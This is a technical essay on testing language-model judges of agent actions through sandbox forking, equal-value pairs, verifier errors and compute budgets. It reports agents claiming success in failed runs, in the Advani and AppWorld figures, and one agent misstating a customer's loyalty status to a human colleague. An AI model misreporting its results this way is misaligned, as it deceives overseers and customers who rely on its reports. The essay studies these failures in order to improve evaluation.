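| Cost of forking | Trained with forks | Trained without forks |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Twice as high | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Four times as high | 33.2% | 33.4% |

The advantage disappeared between a twofold and a fourfold increase. The exact point is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. For a tester, a slow restore can make an otherwise sensible experiment take too long.

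#### How reliable were the restored copies?

Before training, Li and colleagues removed tasks with unpredictable tests. They ran each task's reference solution three times, varying the random seed and test order, and kept the task only if the results matched. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one source and 9.4% from the other, leaving 3,472 tasks. They also froze the versions of downloadable software packages and replayed recorded responses to web requests.

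The filter is a reasonable precaution, but it checks less than the definition of forkability requires. It runs only the reference solution, so it can miss random failures that appear only after an unusual edit. It can also miss rare failures in the reference solution itself. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, all three runs will still pass about 73% of the time (0.9³).

To test how much imperfect copies matter, the team replaced some tool outputs in forked runs with outputs recorded in other reruns. Replacing the outputs of 10% of steps lowered the trained model's score from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above the 33.4% for training without forks. Using two continuations per fork instead of one recovered 0.6 points.

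That level of noise is tolerable for training but could ruin a bias test. It shifted the average difference between original and forked runs by 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If a tester wants to show that two actions are within 2 points of each other, a shift of that size would take up the whole margin, and running more continuations wouldn't remove it.

### Why a tie doesn't show equality

Both methods produce many ties, and it's tempting to treat them as a free supply of equal-value pairs. But a tie between two runs says little about the values of the actions. The hasty agent succeeds 90% of the time after searching by order number and 45% of the time after searching by surname. If a tester runs each search once, the chance of a tie is

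0.90 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.46

Nearly half of the comparisons would therefore suggest that the searches are equally good.

Ties were even more common in the forks that Li and colleagues recorded. They divided 20,000 forks into three groups:

| Alternative action | Share of forks | Average R(τ) − R(τ̃) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately invalid | 12% | +0.15 |
| Valid, and the forked run failed | 46% | +0.40 |
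| Valid, and the forked run succeeded | 42% | −0.05 |

We can work out the number of ties from the last two rows. When the forked run failed, R(τ̃) was 0, so an average of +0.40 means that the original run succeeded 40% of the time and failed the other 60%. When the forked run succeeded, an average of −0.05 means that the original also succeeded 95% of the time. Ties therefore make up 0.46 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.95, or about 67% of all forks, which is more than 13,000 pairs before counting any in the invalid group. For any of these pairs, a single comparison doesn't establish that the two actions have equal value.

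Invalid actions also need care, because an agent can recover from a badly formed call, and a fork that starts with one can still end in a tie. A judge would be right to score the call lower if the return deducts anything for wasted steps. Resampling alternatives until they passed a basic format check hardly changed the training result (36.4% against 36.2%), but a bias test would need such a check.

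If greedy decoding makes the agent completely predictable, and the environment is too, each action always leads to the same result, so one run is enough to find its value. A tie in Davinci-Tool's procedure would then mean that the tied actions have equal value, but only for the greedy version of the agent. Suppose that, after a surname search, the agent that normally serves customers picks the right customer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. The greedy version might always pick the right customer, so the search would be worth 1 to it but at most 0.6 to the normal agent.

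Agents that use greedy decoding aren't perfectly repeatable in practice either. When Li and colleagues evaluated an untrained agent this way three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

### The missing test of judges

Nobody appears to have published a study that forks a sandbox to build equal-value pairs for testing judges. Several recent papers use similar techniques for other purposes.

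*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) pairs a choice from a successful branch with a choice from a failed one. The two choices must address the same immediate problem, and their descriptions can't mention how the runs ended. Both rules are sensible for any matched pair, but the paper again selects pairs by a difference in outcome.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a language model to compare two complete runs and determine whether they reached the same relevant outcome. The model is not given the reward or the task's hidden instructions. This may be good enough for estimating how consistent an agent is, but it would be circular for testing judges, because the model comparing the runs could share the bias under test.

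The closest study of judges is *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), which uses 462 runs from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. It compares judges' scores for milestone actions, which achieve part of the goal, and no-ops, which achieve nothing. When asked whether the task would succeed after the action, one judge gave milestones an average of 0.632 and no-ops 0.577. Within the same run, the gap was 0.05 for that question and 0.36 when the judge was asked whether the action helped.

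The small gap could be a mistake or roughly right. If the agent has plenty of steps left, a wasted one may barely affect its chance of success. Forking the sandbox at each action and measuring how often the agent succeeds after a milestone and after a no-op would help determine which.

### How to build equal-value pairs

The existing systems already save, restore and verify, so most of the necessary tools are available. The tester mainly needs to choose the actions and interpret the results differently.

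A tester should change one feature of the original action with a fixed rule, such as "search by surname instead of order number" or "read the returns policy a second time before sending the refund". The rest of the action, including any explanation from the agent, should stay the same as far as possible. A sampled alternative is less suitable because it can differ from the original in many ways at once, as reading the documentation differs from reading a test file.

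The first step is to run each action once and compare the resulting states. If they are identical, the tester doesn't need to finish the task. Davinci-Tool already includes a suitable comparison, which ignores details like timestamps.

**Forks are best placed where the agent usually succeeds.** For training, though, forks are wasted where the result is already settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from a model's long solution to a mathematics problem. The team estimated the chance of success at 128 points in the solution by completing it 16 times from each. The chance changed by at least 25 percentage points at only eight of them. A common method for choosing forks placed six of its ten in a stretch where every completion succeeded.

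Such a stretch is a good place to start a bias test. Many alternatives there will have nearly the same value, and high success rates reduce the number of runs needed to prove it. The tester still has to do those runs, because even 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. A judge may also behave differently at decisions that matter more, so some forks should come from less settled points.

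If the tester uses a few trial runs to find promising pairs, the final test should use new runs. An action that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times in a row, so the pairs that look best after a few runs will include some that look good only by chance.

Both branches should be run from a restored copy of the sandbox. Davinci-Tool and Counterfactual Rollout Replay instead compare an original run that never went through a restore with runs that did, so any fault in the restored copy will count against the alternative action.

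In Counterfactual Rollout Replay, forks with valid alternatives failed where the original succeeded in about 18% of all 20,000 cases, and succeeded where the original failed in about 2%. The alternatives were probably worse, since the method excludes the action the model chose first, which is often the one it was most likely to choose. But imperfect copies of the sandbox would also make forks fail more often. To separate the two explanations, a tester could add a branch that restores the state and takes the original action again. If the copies are accurate, its success rate should match that of runs that continued without a restore.

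After each fork, the agent should continue with its usual settings, including its usual randomness. The verifier should also check for side effects, such as exposing a stranger's order.

**The judge should see only the action and what came before it.** Both versions then have the same history, and neither reveals how the task ended. As in other perturbation tests, the tester should ask for each score more than once.

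#### Equal in this database, but not in general

Forking alone doesn't solve the problem of hidden state, because a fork measures an action's value in one particular environment.

Suppose 90% of surnames in the shop's database belong to one customer and 10% belong to two. If the tester forks a run where the surname is unique, the hasty agent will succeed 90% of the time with either search. The values are equal, and the fork will confirm it. But a judge that can't see the database has to allow for the other cases. Its best estimate for the surname search is

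0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855

The judge is therefore right to score the surname search 4.5 points lower, even though the two searches are equally good in this database. To test the judge fairly, the tester must either fork runs from a range of databases that look the same to the judge, in the proportions the agent would meet in practice, or show the judge the relevant facts.

### A worked budget

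In Li and colleagues' experiment, each forked run took at least about 5 seconds on one H100 GPU, based on 133 H100-hours for at most 96,000 forks. The runs needed little compute partly because the model was small. Many forks also came late in the task, and a forked run generated roughly 440 tokens on average, compared with about 3,200 for a complete run.

Using that price and the sample-size formula for equivalence tests, we can compare several ways of testing a judge's preference between two kinds of action:

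| What the tester wants to show | Saved points | Runs of each action per point | Total runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions lead to an identical state | 200 | 1 tool call, no continuation | 400 calls | Very few |
| Each pair is equal within 5 points, when the agent succeeds 95% of the time | 200 | 326 | 130,400 | 181 |
| Each pair is equal within 5 points, when the agent succeeds 50% of the time | 200 | 1,714 | 685,600 | 950 |
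| The two kinds of action are equal on average within 2 points | 4,284 | 1 | 8,568 | 12 |

The last option is by far the cheapest way to compare actions that lead to different states. It runs each action once from thousands of saved points and averages the differences. The calculation assumes that the two runs from a saved point end differently 20% of the time. In Li and colleagues' records the figure was about 23% for valid alternatives, and some of those differences reflected real gaps in value. With a 2-point margin, the number of saved points is then

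n = 8.567 × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 4,284

Adding a third branch that repeats the original action, to check the restored copies, would raise the total to 12,852 runs and about 18 H100-hours. The saved points should come from as many tasks as possible, because forks of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

A frontier model would cost much more. If each continuation cost half of Bhardwaj's figure of $5 to $15 for a complete run, 8,568 continuations would cost about $21,000 to $64,000. A company that plans to train an agent on the judge's scores could still afford that.

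The design that takes less compute can estimate a judge's overall preference for searches by order number, but it can't show that the judge was wrong about a particular search, because gains and losses can cancel in an average. To show that, the tester has to test individual pairs, which takes more compute.

Li and colleagues plan to release about 1.4 million fork records, each with both actions, both results and an identifier for the saved state. They suggest using the records to evaluate verifiers, among other things. A tester could also search them for pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the length of a shell command, and run those pairs again. If the saved states are available too, the tester would not have to find suitable points to fork.

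#### Correcting for differences in value

If a judge's score is meant to be a probability of success, the tester doesn't need the two actions to be exactly equal. The forks measure the real difference, so the tester can subtract it:

bias = average difference in scores − average difference in results

Suppose the judge scores searches by order number 6 points higher on average, but in the forked runs their success rate is only 1 point higher. The judge's bias is then about 5 points. With 4,284 saved points and the same 20% rate of different endings, the margin of error from the runs would be about 1.3 points either way.

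This doesn't work for a judge that rates actions from 1 to 5, because nobody knows how many percentage points of success should separate a rating of 4 from a 3. Equal-value pairs avoid this problem, since the judge should give both actions the same rating on any scale.

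## Do results on constructed pairs carry over to real agents?

A judge that does well on constructed pairs may do worse on real agents' actions. Agents may not make the same mistakes that a tester plants, and the verifier that establishes an action's value may be wrong. Sandboxes also contain only what somebody can reset or simulate, which leaves out many of the actions that matter most.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

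Software engineers have faced a similar question for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and counts how many the program's tests detect. A faulty copy, or mutant, might have "<" where the original has "≤", or lack one statement. Engineers use the share of mutants detected, called the mutation score, to grade a set of tests, much as Mohammadi uses planted faults to grade a judge.

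Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. For 73% of the faults, including that test also led to more mutants being detected, which meant that at least one mutant had served as a substitute for the real fault.

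For 32 of the other 95 faults, better mutation rules would have helped, such as a rule that swaps two arguments of the same type. The remaining 63 had no obvious equivalent among mutants. More than half of those were faulty algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. Agent errors probably pose the same difficulty. A tester can easily change an order number, but it's much harder to plant a misguided plan that looks sensible for ten steps.

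Just and colleagues also found that tests with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that a larger set of tests will detect more mutants and more real faults. They found only a weak correlation among sets of the same size. Even so, the sets with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size.

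A recent replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), used 101,123 tests written by 11 language models and found little sign that suite size explained the correlation. Mutation scores were informative for comparing different models' tests, provided that the code the models had read was correct. Together, these studies give some support to using planted faults to compare judges, but much less to expecting a judge that catches 88% of planted faults to catch 88% of real ones.

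Results on constructed pairs could overestimate or underestimate how well a judge does on real agents' actions. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

#### A small test with a real agent

Mohammadi's support desk offers a direct comparison, because a language model also worked there as the agent. It attempted 60 cases under the same written procedure as the script. The rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, and all 13 were early stops. Mohammadi then gave the runs to two of the judges from the October experiment, one that checked every step and one that read only the request and reply:

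| Checker's verdict on the real agent's run | Runs | Flagged by the step-checking judge | Flagged by the reply-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| No fault found | 47 | 4 | 18 |

The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%) but only 46% of the real ones, probably because the agent's final messages differed. After a planted early stop, the agent tells the customer it is looking into the matter, which makes the unfinished work easy to notice. In the seven real cases the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as though it had resolved the request. The program that plants the faults never produces this kind of early stop.

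A tester couldn't have predicted the drop by matching the mix of fault types. Every fault the checker found was an early stop, so a forecast based on that mix would still have been 88%. The real faults looked different to the judge from the planted ones, even though they had the same label.

With only 13 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's catch rate runs from about 19% to 75%. Ten of the faults come from one kind of case, where the shop had already refunded the order. The same model served as agent and judge, which may have made the judge more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

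The reply-only judge seems to do better on the real early stops, but this may be misleading. In the August experiment, it flagged 10 of 16 clean runs in which the shop had already refunded the order, so it might have flagged many of the early stops even if they had contained no fault.

The 47 runs without a reported fault may still contain faults, since the checker misses repeated lookups and invented promises. The step-checking judge flagged four of these runs, and all four repeated a call, so some of those flags may be justified.

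Real failures can also be easier to notice than planted ones, because agents often make several mistakes in the same run. Fan and colleagues report that people labelled 32% to 65% of the steps in AgentProcessBench's failed runs as incorrect, depending on the type of task. The benchmark's inheritance rule accounts for some of these labels. Still, a judge that misses the first error in such a run will often have another chance to notice a problem, whereas a run with one planted fault may offer only one chance.

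### What happens if the verifier is wrong?

Forking a sandbox measures how often the verifier passes the runs that follow an action. This pass rate equals the action's value only if the verifier is right.

Some errors do little damage. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails a share m of good runs and wrongly passes a share f of bad ones. If an action's true success rate is p, its measured rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. The measured difference between actions a and b is then

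(1 − m − f)(p_a − p_b)

If the verifier makes random errors, two equally good actions still look equal on average, but a real difference between actions looks smaller than it is. For example, if the verifier passes 10% of failed runs and fails 10% of successful ones, a gap of 5 percentage points in success rate is measured as 4. This holds only if the verifier's error rates are the same after both actions, which isn't true of a verifier that ignores side effects.

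Suppose the shop is sending a replacement lamp to a customer who has moved. The agent can change the address on that order or on the customer's whole account. Changing the account sometimes redirects another parcel, such as a present for the customer's mother. The verifier checks only where the lamp goes. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Change the address on the order | Change the address on the account |
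|---|---|---|
| Runs the verifier passes | 95% | 95% |
| Share of those that misdirect another parcel | 0% | 20% |
| True value, if a misdirected parcel counts as failure | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Judge's score | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The judge is exactly right, but the tester will conclude that the actions are equal and that the judge has a bias of 0.19 against changing the account. Running more continuations will only make the tester more confident in this mistake. If the developer then adjusts the judge to remove the supposed bias, the judge will lose a useful preference for the safer action.

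#### Successes that break the rules

Real benchmarks have similar blind spots. Cao and colleagues ran three agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then checked the runs for six kinds of violation. Here are the success rates before and after removing runs with a violation:

| Agent | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violation found | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation found |
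|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral-Large-3 does better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks by the first measure but worse by the second. The team read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each agent. That review can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 also judged its own runs.

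In one of these runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. The colleague might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The run passed anyway, because the verifier checked only that the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged. If a tester forked this run and compared an honest summary with the false one, the verifier would pass both.

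A verifier can also be too strict. Another simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket because of a family emergency, but the airline's rules didn't allow it. The agent refused, then offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made this legitimate booking, the run would have failed, because the verifier treated any change to the database as an error.

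#### Failures that agents report as successes

Agents sometimes claim success in runs that failed, which is a reason for caution about avoiding these problems by having a language model read each run and decide whether it succeeded. Advani examined 9,876 runs from a newer version of the same benchmark, and the verifier marked 1,730 of them as failures. In 616 of those (36%), the agent's last message claimed success, and in 753 it admitted failure, asked to continue or handed the case to a person. The rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a manual check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

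The pattern also appeared in AppWorld, the simulated world of everyday apps, where agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database. Two agent designs produced 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and in 76% of them the agent had recorded "success".

The judges that could barely tell false claims from real successes did little better when Advani told them exactly what the task required. They date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But if a tester uses a judge like these as the verifier, an action that makes the agent's replies more confident could appear more valuable than it is.

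Pairs of actions that lead to the same state avoid much of this difficulty, since no verifier has to decide which result is better. But the comparison of states has to include messages as well as database rows, or it will miss cases like the false Gold membership.

### What does a sandbox leave out?

Any test that requires repeatable experiments excludes some of the cases it is meant to represent. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 bug fixes. They could compile both versions of the program for 836 of them, reproduce the fault for 437, and separate the fault from unrelated changes for 357. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to faults that an automated test can't trigger.

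Sandboxes select actions in a similar way. Planarian rejects requests that it can't undo, and Li and colleagues removed software tasks whose tests gave unpredictable results. File edits and database updates pass these filters easily, so they will make up a large share of the tested actions. Testers usually have to simulate or leave out emails to real people and payments through real banks.

A simulated mail service can record that the agent sent a message, but not that the customer misunderstood it and complained two weeks later. If an agent approves refunds too readily, each refund may look harmless in a sandbox that closes after an hour. Over many runs, though, customers may learn to claim for lamps that aren't broken, and staff may stop checking the agent's work because it rarely asks for help.

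#### How simulation changes the results

Simulators also introduce faults, such as the early ending that prevented the $186 booking. Cao and colleagues found a second such case, in which a $771 booking never went through. Among the Mistral-Large-3 successes they reviewed, 14 seemed to show a mismatch between what the agent said and what it did. Four of those resulted from how the simulator ended the conversation, not from an agent error.

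Some researchers try to correct for such faults by instructing the judge to allow for them. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) tells the judge not to penalise an agent for empty responses or similar simulator failures if its tool call was reasonable. *CIPO* (2026) tells the judge to assess the agent's strategy and ignore simulator faults, and adds a separate check based on the environment.

This is fair when the aim is to compare how agents choose tools. But real services also return empty responses, and an action's value depends partly on how well the agent handles them. A judge that has learned to overlook empty responses may be too lenient when the shop's order system has lost an order.

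The environment's design may also affect which mistakes agents make. False claims of success accounted for 45% of failures in Advani's airline runs and 48% in the retail runs, but only 3% in the telecom runs, where the simulated customer could also check and change things. Telecom was the only set of tasks with this feature and had just 15 false claims, so something else about it could explain the difference. A tester who used only the telecom tasks would learn little about how a judge handles false claims.

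Results can fail to carry over even between similar sandboxes. Advani trained a simple text classifier to detect false claims, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks from the same mix of domains. When the classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.70. It relied partly on words specific to each business. Language-model judges may transfer better, but a tester would have to check.

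These examples show how a simulation can distort a test, but not how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. Measuring that would require giving the same agent matched requests from both.

The best reply to the selection problem is that context-only tests don't need a sandbox. A tester can add a false note from a reviewer to the record of a real email or payment and ask the judge for a new score without repeating the action. But these tests still can't show how the judge ranks different irreversible actions.

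### What can partial remedies achieve?

**Testers can use natural errors as well as planted ones.** Just and colleagues built pairs from real faults by starting with the corrected program and putting only the original fault back. A tester could do something similar with agents by restoring the state just before a real mistake, supplying the correct action, and letting the run continue. For Mohammadi's early stops, that would mean resuming after the order lookup and completing the procedure. The tester could then compare paired discrimination on natural faults with that on planted faults of the same type.

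Collecting natural faults takes more work than planting them, but it is manageable. At the rate in Mohammadi's experiment, about 460 runs would yield 100 natural faults. If the judge still caught 46% of them, the confidence interval would shrink from 19–75% to roughly 36–56%. The method would still miss natural faults that nobody recognises.

**Comparing the results of several verifiers can reveal mistakes in each.** In the address example, comparing the whole database would reveal the redirected parcel that the narrower check misses. In the $186 booking, the whole-database check was wrong, and a narrower check that the original reservation was intact would have allowed the new booking. A tester could accept pairs on which the verifiers agree and have people review the rest. Adding a check of the agent's messages against the tool responses would catch errors like the false Gold membership.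 The verifiers could still agree and miss a consequence that none of them can detect, such as a complaint two weeks later.

**Separate results for each type of action show where evidence is thin.** Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of faulty and clean runs, with these invented results:

| Type of action | Pairs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 150 | +0.96 |
| Reversible updates | 40 | +0.80 |
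| Irreversible actions | 10 | +0.20 |
| All pairs | 200 | +0.89 |

The overall figure is high mainly because three quarters of the pairs are lookups. If 20% of the faults in the real shop involved lookups, 30% reversible updates and 50% irreversible actions, the same judge's discrimination would be about +0.53. That estimate would be uncertain, since half of its weight would come from ten pairs. But a developer who saw the separate figures for each type of action would know not to rely on the judge to approve refunds.
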